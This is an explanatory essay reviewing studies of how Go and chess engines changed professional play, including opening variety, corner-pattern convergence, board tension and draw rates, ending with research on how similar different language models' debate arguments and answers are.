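Go engines changed how professionals treat the 3-3 point, which lies diagonally between the corner and the star point where players often place their first stone. According to Asia Business Daily's *Go's 'SamSam'*, beginners used to invade there early, while more skilled players considered the move taboo. Engines invade there early and often, and professionals took up the habit. A new move like this adds variety when the first few players try it, but makes play more uniform once everyone does.

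The strongest players changed most. Choi and colleagues compared the top and bottom tenths of ranked professionals. The two groups' play was about equally concentrated in a few patterns before Leela, and then became more so in both groups, especially the top one. By 2021, the ten leading patterns made up 66.8% of those that top players used and 52.6% of those that bottom players used, up from 4.0% and 2.5% in 2003. The comparison with 2003 exaggerates the narrowing because it tracks patterns chosen for their later popularity and leaves out those that were popular in 2003.

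Top players, who are best able to find their own moves, converged more than weaker professionals did. Choi and colleagues suggest that top players gain more from an engine because they can work out why its moves are good and how to continue after them. Top players also had no stronger human to learn from. They may also prepare more thoroughly because they expect well-prepared opponents.

Professionals also began to spend less time during games on the corner patterns and more on the later stages, which they can't prepare for. We would expect this if they had learned the patterns at home, and it supports tuesdaybornwhale's account of how they play the opening.

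The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group of professionals without engines. Instead, it infers the engines' effect from a sudden change after years of steady figures. That is fairly persuasive, because star players, game databases and older software had all been around for years without changing the figures. Still, the effect of anything else that changed in 2017 would look the same in the data.

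The method may also miss some of the new variety. It drops cases in which the players stopped alternating in the corner, such as when one ignored a move and played elsewhere. Morse thinks the main lesson of the engines is that either side can leave a pattern at any point if a more valuable move is available, whereas players used to complete any pattern they had begun. If professionals now leave patterns more often, the eight-move patterns omit part of what they learned.

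### Four centuries of opening moves

Beheim's data cover a much longer period, but his measure is much coarser. He used 118,348 games without handicaps, played between humans from 1600 to 2024, and looked only at each side's first move. To check whether two moves were enough to describe an opening, he compared the first 50 moves of 6,000 randomly chosen games and found that games with the same first two moves tended to stay similar. The two moves therefore identify a family of openings, but not what happens within it.

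The largest burst of variety came in the early 20th century, when young Japanese professionals abandoned openings that had been standard for generations. The effective number peaked at 25.7, among only 197 recorded players. Most of the experiments disappeared after the Second World War, but variety recovered in the 1970s and early 1980s. Around 1985, an opening in which both players start on star points in neighbouring corners became very popular and displaced many rarer ones. Variety then fell to a low in 1996 and to its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

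After AlphaGo, first moves became moderately more varied. Their year-to-year turnover jumped in 2018 and then returned to its earlier level. The third to fifth moves followed the same pattern. Engines brought back a few rare openings, but no new family of openings appeared.

The number of players seems to affect how varied their play is. Beheim found an inverse-U relation, with the most variety at intermediate numbers of players. Variety peaked in the early 1980s, when there were about half as many players as today, and the largest populations had the lowest variety on record. He also used records of who played whom to detect communities of players, and found that many small communities gave way to a few large ones as variety fell. Opponents usually exchange ideas by reviewing their game together afterwards. In large, well-connected groups, a good move can reach everyone before rival ideas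 have time to develop.

This explanation is plausible, but Beheim's data can't establish it. The number of players rose along with international travel, computer databases and internet access, so the effects are hard to separate. The communities are also inferred from who played whom, which depends partly on how organisers arrange tournaments. A student who learns from a book or video isn't linked to its author in such a network.

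Beheim also drew trees of the first seven moves, which come closer to the corner patterns. In the large family that starts with two star points, the number of common continuations grew a great deal in the internet era and shrank again after AlphaGo, even as the choice of family became slightly more varied.

### More complicated positions

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) followed professional games past the opening, through their first 200 moves, and measured "tension", which is how much the different parts of the board depend on one another. A player can settle one area at a time when tension is low, but as it rises, a single move can change the fate of several groups of stones.

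They treat each position as a network. Its nodes are connected groups of stones and contested areas, which are empty regions where KataGo's prediction of the final owner is uncertain. To find the links, they place a stone on a random empty point and record how the predicted ownership changes around every node, then repeat this many times. The strength of the link between nodes i and j is

w_ij = e^(−d_ij/L) × |average of Δ_iΔ_j| × √(E_iE_j) / 19

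Here d_ij is the distance between nodes i and j, and L is a length that shrinks as the board fills up, so distant nodes have weaker links. Δ_i is the change in predicted ownership around node i. The average of Δ_iΔ_j is far from zero only if ownership around the two nodes tends to change together. E_i adjusts for how exposed a group is to capture, how much open space it touches, or how large a contested area is. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these links, and it grows when many nodes have strong links at the same time. Adding up the average tension over the first 200 moves gives one figure for each period.

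The data cover about 150 games for each four-year period since 1980, from major tournaments with long thinking times. The figure was roughly level until 2007 and started to climb after 2008, well before AlphaGo. It peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed above its old level.

Cerioli and colleagues link the start of the trend to programs such as Crazy Stone, which chose moves by simulating large numbers of games. This is the weakest part of their account, because programs of that time could not beat professionals without a handicap, and the corner patterns that Choi and colleagues studied did not change before 2017. The straight line that Cerioli and colleagues fit to their 12 periods shows a clear upward trend, but it can't show when the trend began or what caused it.

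The case for a real change of style is stronger. Among amateurs, tension falls steadily from beginners to the strongest players, because beginners start many small fights that they leave unresolved. If professionals had merely become more skilled in the old way, we might expect their tension to have fallen too. Their simple habits, such as how far they play from the previous move, have barely changed since 2016, and the small changes are not towards the habits of the programs with the highest tension. Professionals seem to leave more of the board unsettled for longer, which is harder to memorise than a corner pattern.

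This also bears on the dispute over whether engines changed anything after the opening. Play before and after 2016 differs clearly in the middle of the game, where tension is highest, but that doesn't prove the players got better. In evenly balanced positions, humans still make errors more often through the late middle game, while programs in computer tournaments continue to make few.

The measure has two limits as evidence about variety. KataGo determines both the contested areas and the links, so the measure partly reflects how one engine evaluates positions, although Cerioli and colleagues checked its predictions against another engine, Leela Zero. More importantly, they report averages, and if every professional adopted the same engine-like style, games would become more complicated while players became more alike.

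### How novelty and concentration rose together

The four studies seem to disagree mainly because they count different things.

| Study | What it counts | Games from | After the engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | Quality of moves, and the first new move on the whole board | 1950–2021 | Better moves, and new ones earlier |
| Choi and colleagues | Eight-move patterns in one corner | 2003–2021 | Effective number down from about 200 to about 20 |
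| Beheim | Each side's first move | 1600–2024 | Variety up moderately from a low in 2012; brief burst of turnover in 2018 |
| Cerioli and colleagues | How far parts of the board depend on each other | 1980–2026 | Higher, after a rise that began around 2008 |

The results for novelty and for corner patterns can both be true, although they look the hardest to reconcile. Suppose all professionals use the same five corner patterns. A board has four corners, so there are 5⁴ = 625 combinations, not counting the order in which the corners are filled. If an engine adds a sixth pattern, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations, and all 671 additional ones contain the new pattern. Hundreds of games could therefore be new as whole boards even though every player in them copied the same sequence.

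Twenty equally common patterns would give 160,000 combinations across the four corners, more than all the games in Beheim's data. Players have less freedom than this because they choose a pattern partly to suit the stones in neighbouring corners. But they don't have to complete four patterns to produce something new. More than half of the first new moves come before move 10, when players have usually put a stone or two in each corner and are starting to fight in one of them.

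The novelty that Shin and colleagues found and the concentration that Choi and colleagues found can therefore have the same cause. Players dropped many old patterns for a few new ones, and each new pattern made many whole-board positions possible. If this is right, novelty should fade as players use up the new combinations, while the concentration could last. The data in both studies end in 2021, too early to test this. Beheim's data run to 2024 and show that turnover in the first few moves settled down.

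The arithmetic doesn't explain why first moves became more varied while corner patterns became less so. One plausible reason is that several first moves may have almost the same estimated chance of winning, so a player who wants to win can pick any of them. Once a fight in a corner begins, a wrong reply can lose points immediately, and everyone who checks the position with an engine gets the same correction.

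### AI or the internet

Online Go servers appeared in the early 1990s, and digital archives of games followed. By the time strong engines arrived, players around the world could already watch the same games and copy the same moves. Some of the similarity in play that people attribute to AI might therefore be due to the internet.

Variety in the first moves was lowest in 2012, so most of the loss came before AI. The internet can't explain all of it, because the decline began around 1985, before online Go servers existed, when players from China, Japan and South Korea were already meeting regularly in international tournaments. An admired player could also make a move fall out of use. Beheim describes a reply that was popular in the 1980s and early 1990s and had a respectable record of wins. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen called it poor, and it vanished from professional games soon afterwards.

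The share of the four most common corner patterns stayed at about one in ten between 2003 and 2016, even though professionals had online play, databases and a growing international community. It roughly tripled soon after engines became available, and AI is by far the best explanation. The study starts too late to show whether corner patterns had already narrowed in the 1980s and 1990s, as first moves did, so 200 may itself have been a reduced number.

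The rise in tension began when the internet was widespread and engines were still weak, and it peaked just after AlphaGo. Better access to other people's games might have started it and engines might have sped it up, but no one has tested this.

The effects of Go engines and the internet shouldn't be divided into percentages, because the two work together. An engine on a single computer would have changed the play of only a few people. The internet let everyone download the same program, and let players who didn't use it learn its moves from recorded games. A better estimate of AI's own effect would require comparing professionals who got access to engines at different times but had the same access to other people's games.

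### What players say

Lee Sedol retired three years after he lost to AlphaGo. He told Michelle Kim of MIT Technology Review that he had learned Go as an art, and that it is no longer art if players copy their moves "from an answer key" (February 2026 feature, quoted on a computer chess forum in towforce, 2026, *Article*). A top player, also named Kim, says in the same feature that the engine seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension". According to the feature, neither she nor Shin Jin-seo understands all of its moves, which is consistent with players adopting patterns before they know the reasons for them. Digital Watch reports that many fans and players find the resulting openings repetitive.

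Morse is more positive. He thinks top professionals memorise fewer long sequences than before AI and rely more on general principles of how an engine approaches an opening. He also says they now apply few of the lessons from playing against AI when they play each other. That would suggest some variety has come back since 2021, when the data on corner patterns end. The evidence is weak, though, because Morse says he doesn't know well how the very top players use engines.

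He sees more harm among weaker players, who have become too sure that each position has one right move. When he was learning, he would guess after a game that some other move might have been better and try it the next time. A beginner who looks up the engine's answer first never makes that guess. If this is common, engines lead the players with the least to lose from experimenting to experiment less, and surveys of professional games would not show this.

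In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which Morse values at about 18 points. He lost the first and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points. KataGo opened the first game with a very unusual approach to a corner. Shin thought the engine was trying to trick him, defended too much, then overcompensated by attacking. In the second game, he chose an enormous corner pattern known as the flying knife. According to the Guangzhou newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), he wanted to fill as much of the board as possible and protect his lead. Morse says he played the fight there perfectly because he had memorised KataGo's own answers.

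These games suggest why professionals learn the same patterns and why depending on them can be risky. A memorised pattern lets a human get through a fight that would otherwise be too complicated, but it does not help against an opponent who avoids it. Three games are too few to measure either effect, and the conditions favoured the human, since KataGo had only 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin Jin-seo's turns.

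Engines have also made strong training available to many more people. Morse says he would once have had to go to Asia to find enough strong players to answer his questions. Even in South Korea, a student can't always consult a top professional. Digital Watch reports that elite training circles were historically closed to women, and that women have used engines to catch up. Griffin (2026) notes in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* that in 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, and that others have since reached finals.

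The timing is consistent with an effect of engines, but none of these accounts separates that effect from other changes, such as more women turning professional. Wider access also doesn't necessarily benefit everyone equally. All the professionals Choi and colleagues studied could use a public engine from 2017, but the highest-ranked adopted its patterns more than the lowest-ranked did.

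## What chess engines did to human play

People have been learning from machines for longer in chess than in Go. The first commercial chess computer went on sale in 1977, 40 years before Go professionals had a public AI to study with. The program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and elite players have prepared with engines since the late 1990s. Chess also offers the best evidence of a force that works against convergence. Every opponent has studied the popular openings, so players have a reason to avoid them.

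### Training with early chess computers

Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, used the Cold War to test whether early chess computers made people better at chess. Shops in Western Europe sold the computers from 1977. No Soviet manufacturer made a competitive one, and a Western embargo on electronics made imports almost impossible until about 1989. If the computers helped, Western players should have pulled ahead during those 12 years, then lost their lead once Soviet players had access too.

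The ratings of about 19,000 tournament players followed this pattern. Access to chess computers added about 11 points on average to a player's Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. Against a previously equal opponent, that gain would raise a player's expected score from 50% to 51.6% of the available points, with a draw counting as half a point. In games between players from the two regions, access raised the chance of winning by six percentage points, which is more than an 11-point gain would suggest, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Gaessler and Piezunka knew where players lived but not who owned a chess computer, so the effect on people who actually trained with one was probably larger.

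Other details also suggest that the machines caused the improvement, rather than some other difference between the regions. Early chess computers always opened with the same move when they had the white pieces, so people usually took White themselves. Western players' moves improved more in their games with White, although the difference between the colours could be due to chance. The gains were also mainly among players weaker than the best machine on sale. Players in countries with few chess events gained more, and players with access to the machines entered fewer tournaments, which suggests that they were replacing human training partners with a machine.

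People blunder when they are tired or distracted, and a player who trains mostly against a computer sees fewer such blunders. Gaessler and Piezunka counted a move as a blunder if it was among the tenth of moves that most damaged the position. An opponent's blunder raised the chance of winning by 32.4 percentage points for players without access to chess computers and by 29.6 points for players with access. Gaessler and Piezunka conclude that people who trained with machines did not learn to exploit human mistakes, but the figures show only that these players exploited mistakes slightly less well. Even in games with a blunder, players with access won more often than players without. This may partly explain the gap, since a player who is already likely to win has less to gain from an opponent's mistake.

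Chess computers seem to have kept players closer in strength. Between 1980 and 1988, the standard deviation of ratings grew by about 7 points in Western Europe and 15 in the Soviet Union. Gaessler and Piezunka scored 21 million moves for quality but didn't measure their variety, so their study doesn't show whether people also played more alike.

### First moves over five centuries

White has 20 possible first moves. The most common are 1.e4 and 1.d4, which move the pawns in front of the king and queen, respectively, forward two squares. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) measured the Shannon entropy of first moves in recorded human games and in the self-taught AlphaZero. It reports entropy in bits, so raising two to that power gives the order-one effective number of first moves.

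| First moves | Entropy (bits) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Humans, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after training, three runs | 2.76–3.02 | 6.8–8.1 |

At first, almost all human players opened with 1.e4, and they slowly added alternatives, while AlphaZero started with all 20 possible first moves equally likely and discarded the bad ones. AlphaZero's final figure is higher than the human one partly because its training games include deliberate randomness, so it still sometimes plays poor moves. The earliest human figure is based on only 135 games.

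The human figures stop at about the time elite players got strong engines. Olson's *How chess openings rose and fell, 1850 to 2026* extends the record with 1.2 million tournament games. In the 1860s, 93% of games began with 1.e4. By the 1940s its share had fallen to about 42%, roughly level with 1.d4. The mix has barely changed since the 1970s, with 1.e4 opening about 43% of games, 1.d4 about 37%, and two quieter moves about 18% between them. Those shares give an effective number of first moves of about 3.4, close to the figure from McGrath and colleagues.

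Olson's data include every recorded game before 1970 but only games between players rated at least 2400 after that, so comparisons between the two periods are risky. The stability since 1970 is more reliable and covers the whole period in which engines went from weak to superhuman. Engines did not make players' first moves more alike, probably because, as in Go, several first moves are about equally good.

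### Further into the opening

Black's reply to 1.e4 has changed more. The two main answers are 1...e5, which mirrors White's move, and 1...c5, the Sicilian Defence. Olson finds that 1...e5 fell from about 85% of these games in the 1860s to about 20% in the 1990s, then climbed back to almost 40% by the 2020s. He credits engines with restoring the reputation of some very solid 1...e5 lines.

Black's replies to 1.e4 have probably become more concentrated, even though an old move came back. The Sicilian has kept between 40% and 50% of these games since the 1960s. If Olson's rounded figures are right, the two main replies together had at most about 70% in the 1990s and have roughly 80% or more now, so the other replies must have become less common.

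One of the solid lines is the Berlin Defence, a reply to the Ruy Lopez opening. Experts long thought it slightly worse for Black than the usual move, 3...a6. It became fashionable after Vladimir Kramnik used it to take the world title from Kasparov in 2000. Kramnik grew up in the Soviet Union without chess computers, and he won the title 17 years before AlphaZero, so the Berlin's popularity is due partly to a champion's prestige and partly to engines.

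AlphaZero also shows how arbitrary an engine's recommendation can be. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times from different random starting points and looked at its reply to the Ruy Lopez. Two runs gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave 3...a6 nearly as much. In theory, the two moves are about equally good. If every player learned from a single run, nearly all of them might play the same reply, and chance would decide which one. If they learned from several runs, both replies would stay in use.

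Players' choices converge at some points in an opening and vary at others. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman, 2023) shows that after 1.e4 c5 an overwhelming majority of players choose the same second move for White. Five moves into the Najdorf Sicilian, a branch of the same opening, White has nine continuations that each average at least 2% of games. Some of these have been popular for decades, one has nearly disappeared, and another has quickly become more popular. Players tend to treat the early moves as a single unit and make their real choice at the end of it.

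### Do grandmasters now play alike?

Many players think engines have made chess more uniform. For *Mixture of Masters* (2026), Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues surveyed 50 people, mostly competitors at an international university tournament in Bologna in September 2025. Sixty percent agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in style. But the questionnaire described this worry just before asking about it, which may have encouraged people to agree. The survey also didn't measure style itself, and few respondents were professionals.

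The same paper also covers about 61,000 games played by ten leading grandmasters between 1984 and 2025. Frisoni and colleagues sorted the openings into 3,627 named types. With a given colour, a grandmaster's most common opening usually made up only 2% to 5% of his games. After 15 moves by each side, 3.5% of games still followed a sequence that appeared elsewhere in the collection. About 60% of repeated sequences came from one player repeating himself and 40% from different players following the same line.

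These figures probably overstate how varied the grandmasters' openings are. A list of 3,627 openings splits closely related lines into separate types. Two games also count as different if they reach the same position through the same moves in a different order. And more than half of the games come from online platforms, where many games are fast and less is at stake than in a major tournament. A grandmaster may experiment online but return to a few well-prepared lines when a title depends on the result.

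Frisoni and colleagues also used the data to test individual style. They trained a separate small language model on the games of each of ten grandmasters, then tested how well it predicted his moves in games left out of its training. For nine of the ten, the model trained on the player's own games predicted more of his moves than the other models did on average, but the advantage was always under four percentage points. A related test measured how much probability the models gave to the moves played. There, a player's own model had its largest advantage in the opening and kept some of it until the end of the game. The players still differ, but most of what these models can predict about one grandmaster is also true of the others.

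Frisoni and colleagues pooled four decades of games, so none of this shows whether the differences are shrinking. The respondents might be right that playing styles have become more alike, even if much variety remains. Testing their claim would require tracking the effective number of lines at a fixed depth from before engines to now, as Choi and colleagues did for corner patterns in Go. For chess, the best available evidence suggests that first moves have not converged since the 1970s, that replies to 1.e4 probably have, and that grandmasters share prepared lines for a while before almost every game diverges from earlier ones.

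### More draws since 2020

Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, was the first version of the free chess engine to evaluate positions with a neural network. It runs on an ordinary laptop and gained about 130 Elo points over version 11 in games between engines. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, examined 3.9 million slow tournament games from March 2015 to November 2023. Draws rose from about 24% of games before the Covid pandemic to about 28% afterwards, with almost no upward trend beforehand.

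Ben-Moshe and Genesove found that draws still rose by about four percentage points among pairs who had played each other with the same colours both before and after the interruption, so a change in who was playing does not explain the rise. The new results resemble those of stronger players, who draw more often. Games between players rated 2000 now end in a draw as often as games between players rated 2144 once did, and players rated 1700 now draw as often as players rated 1906 did. Ratings barely moved because they measure players against each other, and nearly everyone seems to have improved.

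The higher draw rate could mean that players now know the same safe lines, but it could equally mean that they make fewer mistakes in openings as varied as before. Ben-Moshe and Genesove had data on results but not on moves, and they didn't observe who used an engine. The pandemic also stopped most in-person chess for about 18 months, so players may have changed how they prepare, or how willing they are to accept a draw, for reasons unrelated to Stockfish. The draw rate is therefore decent evidence that the way people play has changed, but weak evidence that they play more alike.

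Their account does give one reason to expect more copying. Engines were already far stronger than people before 2020, but players sometimes doubted the engines' evaluations of slow, blocked positions. Ben-Moshe and Genesove argue that the new version almost entirely removed this doubt, so players stopped questioning the engine's recommendations and concentrated on understanding them. If so, players now have less reason to reject the engine's moves. But players who all trust the same engine can also guess what their opponents have prepared.

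### Measuring anti-conformity

Lappo and colleagues tested whether players avoid popular moves. Their database holds 3.45 million games from 1971 to 2019 between players rated 2000 or more. The starting point of their model is random copying: each year, players pick moves from the previous year's games, so a move's expected share stays the same. The model then allows for transmission biases by giving each move a weight:

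w_i = p_i × f_i(p_i) × exp(β_i · y_i)

Here p_i is the share of players who chose move i last year, and the move's expected share this year is w_i divided by the sum of all the weights. The function f_i depends on the move's popularity, and players are anti-conformist if f_i falls as popularity rises. The list y_i contains the move's average result among all players, its average result among the top 50, and how often the top 50 played it. The coefficients β_i measure the effect of each. A large effect of results among all players indicates success bias, and a large effect of what the top 50 do indicates prestige bias.

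Black's main replies to 1.d4, for example, are 1...d5, which blocks White's pawn, and 1...Nf6, which brings out a knight. The share of 1...d5 rose on average from 1980 to 2005 and then fell, while 1...Nf6 did the opposite. In the model Lappo and colleagues fitted, each move had an advantage when it was less common and a disadvantage when it was more common. The expected share of 1...d5 differs from what random copying would give by up to 1.9 percentage points a year. Neither the moves' results nor the habits of the top 50 players seemed to affect which move players chose.

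A pull of under two points a year is small, but it recurs every year and always works against the most popular move. It doesn't guarantee variety among the very best players, though. In the world championship matches of 2016, 2018 and 2021, players answered 1.d4 with 1...Nf6 in all but one game.

Some moves in two other positions followed different patterns. In the Caro-Kann Defence, White's exchange of pawns on move three became less popular as players lost games with it, which suggests success bias. In the Najdorf Sicilian, White's small pawn move 6.h3 was chosen more often than random copying would predict, however common it already was, and its rise followed good results by the top 50 players. Lappo and colleagues note that strong engines introduced many such pawn moves at the side of the board, and that top players often have teams who study engine suggestions. An idea can therefore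 pass from an engine to a few elite players, and from them to everyone else.

Chance also affects which moves survive. Lappo and colleagues estimate that each move's share of play fluctuates as if players had looked at about 22% of the previous year's games that began with 1.d4, and about 45% of those in the Najdorf. They relate these percentages to the effective population size. Many thousands of games begin with 1.d4 each year, so even 22% is a large sample, and chance alone is unlikely to eliminate a main reply soon.

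The evidence for anti-conformity comes from only three positions, which occur in about 1.25 million of the games in the database. The model that Lappo and colleagues fitted to them also leaves out how strong each move is. If analysts find a good answer to a popular reply, players will drop that reply because it got worse, but in the model this could look like a dislike of popular moves. This is less of a worry for 1...d5 and 1...Nf6, which have both been sound for a century, though new analysis could still have changed which one was easier to play.

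### Why surprise pays

Lappo and colleagues attribute anti-conformity to opponents' preparation. Playing a common line can lead to positions the opponent knows best, while a rare move forces the opponent to think for themselves with the clock running. They did not measure whether surprised opponents play worse, but every respondent in the survey by Frisoni and colleagues agreed that surprise and variability still matter between human opponents.

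A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when this reward can keep variety alive. Suppose there are two openings, and with best play the rare one scores c percentage points less than the common one. An opponent has time to prepare for only one, and prepares for each as often as people play it. Catching an opponent unprepared is worth s percentage points. If x is the share of people who play the rare opening, then on average surprise earns its players s(1 − x) − c, and earns players of the common opening sx. People have no reason to switch when these are equal, which happens at

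x = ½(1 − c/s)

Suppose surprise is worth four points. If the rare opening is otherwise one point weaker than the favourite, 37.5% of people play it. If it is three points weaker, 12.5% do, and if it is four or more points weaker, nobody should. Surprise therefore keeps alternatives in use when they are nearly as good as the favourite, but not when they are clearly worse.

An engine changes this calculation by making sound but neglected moves safer to play. Before engines, a player who tried an unusual move might not know whether it had a strong reply. Now a player can list moves that few people use, discard those the engine scores badly, and study the rest in advance. The best choice may be a move that the engine rates slightly below its top-rated move but has only one good answer, which an unprepared opponent has to find during the game.

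The surprise doesn't last long. Once the game is public, anyone can look up the best reply in seconds, and Lappo and colleagues point out that players can no longer catch many opponents with the same trick. This encourages players to keep finding new ideas, so turnover could be high even if few lines are popular at any one time. The engine also limits the range of surprises. Two players who use the same engine to search for rare but sound moves will often find the same ones, and neither will seriously consider a move that it scores badly.

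Evidence from Go complicates the idea that engines cause anti-conformity. An earlier study by Beheim and others found that Go players tended to favour a popular first move. Lappo and colleagues suggest that chess differs partly because it had strong engines much sooner. But after strong engines reached Go, professionals concentrated on fewer corner patterns. The difference between the games may depend more on how much a rare move weakens a player's position, since surprising an opponent can't make up for a reply that loses a corner fight.

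### Freestyle chess

Players who dislike memorising openings can play Freestyle chess, also known as Chess960 or Fischer Random. The organisers shuffle the pieces on the back row before the game and give both players the same arrangement. Each side's two bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours, and the king must stand between the rooks. These rules allow 960 starting positions, including that of ordinary chess. The format had an official world championship in February 2026.

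Shuffling removes most of the value of memorised preparation. In ordinary chess, players can use their work on an opening whenever an opponent allows it, perhaps many times a year. In Freestyle chess, they learn the starting position only shortly before the game, and each arrangement has a 1 in 960 chance of coming up. Studying one a day would take more than two and a half years, and the player would then have to remember the results. An engine can evaluate all 960 positions, but players can't consult one during the game, so they have to find their own moves from the start.

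Other rule changes can also remove specific lines. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) compared how many openings were playable in several chess variants by training AlphaZero on them and measuring the entropy of its first 20 half-moves, ten by each side. When the rules forbid castling, which moves the king to safety beside a rook, the Berlin Defence disappears. In Torpedo chess, where pawns can advance two squares at any time, fewer games end in draws, but there are also typically fewer playable opening lines. Changing the rules to prevent draws could therefore leave players with less choice.

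Freestyle chess players can still learn general habits from the same engine, such as when to push a pawn at the side of the board or give up material for an attack. But their games could help separate the effect of these habits from that of memory. If strong players chose very similar moves from a position none of them had studied, shared judgement would be the likelier cause. If their moves varied much more than in ordinary openings of similar difficulty, memorised lines would explain more of the similarity in those openings.

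## How similar the answers of different AI models are

Language models from different companies could give their users quite different arguments, because most questions that people argue about have no single best answer. Strong chess engines from different makers, by contrast, often choose the same move because one move is clearly best. If language models did give different arguments, a group whose members used different models would keep more variety than a group whose members all used the same one.

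Researchers measure three things that are easy to confuse. The first is how similar one model's answers are when many people ask it the same question. The second is how closely the answers from different companies' models resemble each other. The third is whether models leave out arguments that people make, which can happen even if the models' answers vary a great deal.

### Human and model essays on the same debates

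Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, ran the most direct test of whether models argue alike. They collected 1,039 short essays on 195 questions from Room for Debate, a *New York Times* series that invited several writers to answer the same question. They added 448 longer replies from 61 forums in the magazine *Boston Review*. Five models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7) then wrote a total of 23,381 essays on the same questions.

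With the plain prompt, each model saw only the debate question and answered it several times. The researchers then picked one representative main argument per model, so the result shows whether the five models agree with each other, and how often a model repeats itself doesn't affect it.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted each essay's main argument and supporting arguments. It then compared arguments from the same debate in pairs and labelled each pair equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. Kim and colleagues counted the first two labels as a match. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs by hand. On whether a pair was a match, the model's labels agreed with each researcher's for 93% of pairs, and the two researchers' labels agreed with each other for 90%.

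An argument is unique if nothing else from the same group in the same debate matches it. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so the researchers calculated the expected share of unique arguments in samples of equal size:

U_m = average over i of C(n − 1 − d_i, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here n is the number of arguments in the group, m is the sample size, d_i is the number of other arguments that match argument i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each fraction is the chance that a sample containing argument i contains none of its matches. Suppose an argument in a group of nine matches one other. A sample of five that includes this argument also includes four of the other eight, so the argument has a one-in-two chance of counting as unique.

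In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. With five models per debate, that is about one unique model argument in every six debates. In the *Boston Review* forums, the figures were 78.6% for humans and 18.4% for models.

One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. The table paraphrases some of the main arguments and counts who made them. The last column covers a second prompt, which asked each model for a set of essays that were as different as possible.

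| Main argument | Human writers (of 9) | Models, plain prompt (of 5) | Models asked for variety (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep basic hygiene, but give up the anxious pursuit of sterility | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Teach and enforce handwashing, because it saves lives | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Social change in the 19th century began the obsession, and advertising sustains it | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Standards of hygiene differ between cultures | 1 | 0 | 1 |
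| Religious purification is a search for the sacred | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Extreme cleanliness cuts people off from each other | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Americans are careful at home and careless in public | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All five models gave the same moderate, sensible answer to the plain prompt, and two of the human writers gave it too. Across all the *New York Times* debates, 77% of the models' main arguments matched at least one writer's. On questions with two clear sides, 63.4% of the models' essays took a strong stance, compared with 76.1% of the human essays.

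The human figure probably overstates how much ordinary people differ. The debate series' editors invited these writers and had good reason to pick people who would disagree. Even if only a third of ordinary people's arguments were unique, that would still be about ten times the models' rate.

The older debates may also have been in the models' training data. To check this, Kim and colleagues looked separately at six *Boston Review* forums from May 2025 to February 2026, which are too recent for some of the models to have been trained on. There, 84.0% of human arguments and 35.6% of model arguments were unique. The models' arguments still overlapped far more than the writers' did, though less than in the full set. Six forums are too few to tell whether that decrease matters.

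### What asking for variety recovers

The second prompt made each model's essays much more varied. The share of main arguments that were unique within one model's set of essays ranged from 45% for GPT-5.5 to 82% for Gemini, which is above the human rate. But each model's essays included only 50% to 55% of the distinct main arguments that the human writers made. Together, the five models' essays included 73.9% of them, with nearly all the arguments that several writers had made but only 67.8% of those that a single writer had made.

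If 65.3% of human arguments are unique in a sample of about five writers, then the other writers in the sample reproduce a given writer's argument only about 35% of the time. A similar number of essays from one model recovers half of the human arguments. The recovery rate is therefore weak evidence that a model asked for variety produces a narrower range of arguments than a panel of people. Between 40% and 52% of the varied arguments matched no human essay, but with only about five writers per debate, many of these may be arguments that none of the writers happened to make. The case that models narrow debate rests mainly on what they produce when nobody asks for variety.

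The models' answers are also alike in how they support a position. In 16 of the *New York Times* debates, at least three human writers and all five models shared a main argument. In those essays, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. Asking the models for variety raised their figure to 22.9%.

Kim and colleagues also gave the models an anonymous description of each human writer's main argument, background and tone. When five models wrote on behalf of the same person, 6.8% of their supporting arguments were unique. When one model wrote for different people, an average of 18.4% were unique. What the user tells the model about the writer seems to affect the variety of arguments more than the choice of model does.

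Human writers tended to support their claims with particular cases, such as the flood defences that failed in Hurricane Sandy, or specific measures, such as complex passwords. Models more often appealed to unnamed research or general principles. General claims match each other more easily than specific ones, which may explain much of the overlap. The models' essays also had a more uniform structure. After a paragraph of support, models moved straight to a proposal 29.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for human writers.

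### Creative tasks and everyday requests

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of requests in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected answers from more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail, including versions of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen. Each model answered each of 100 open-ended requests from real users 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two versions of Qwen gave the same nine words.

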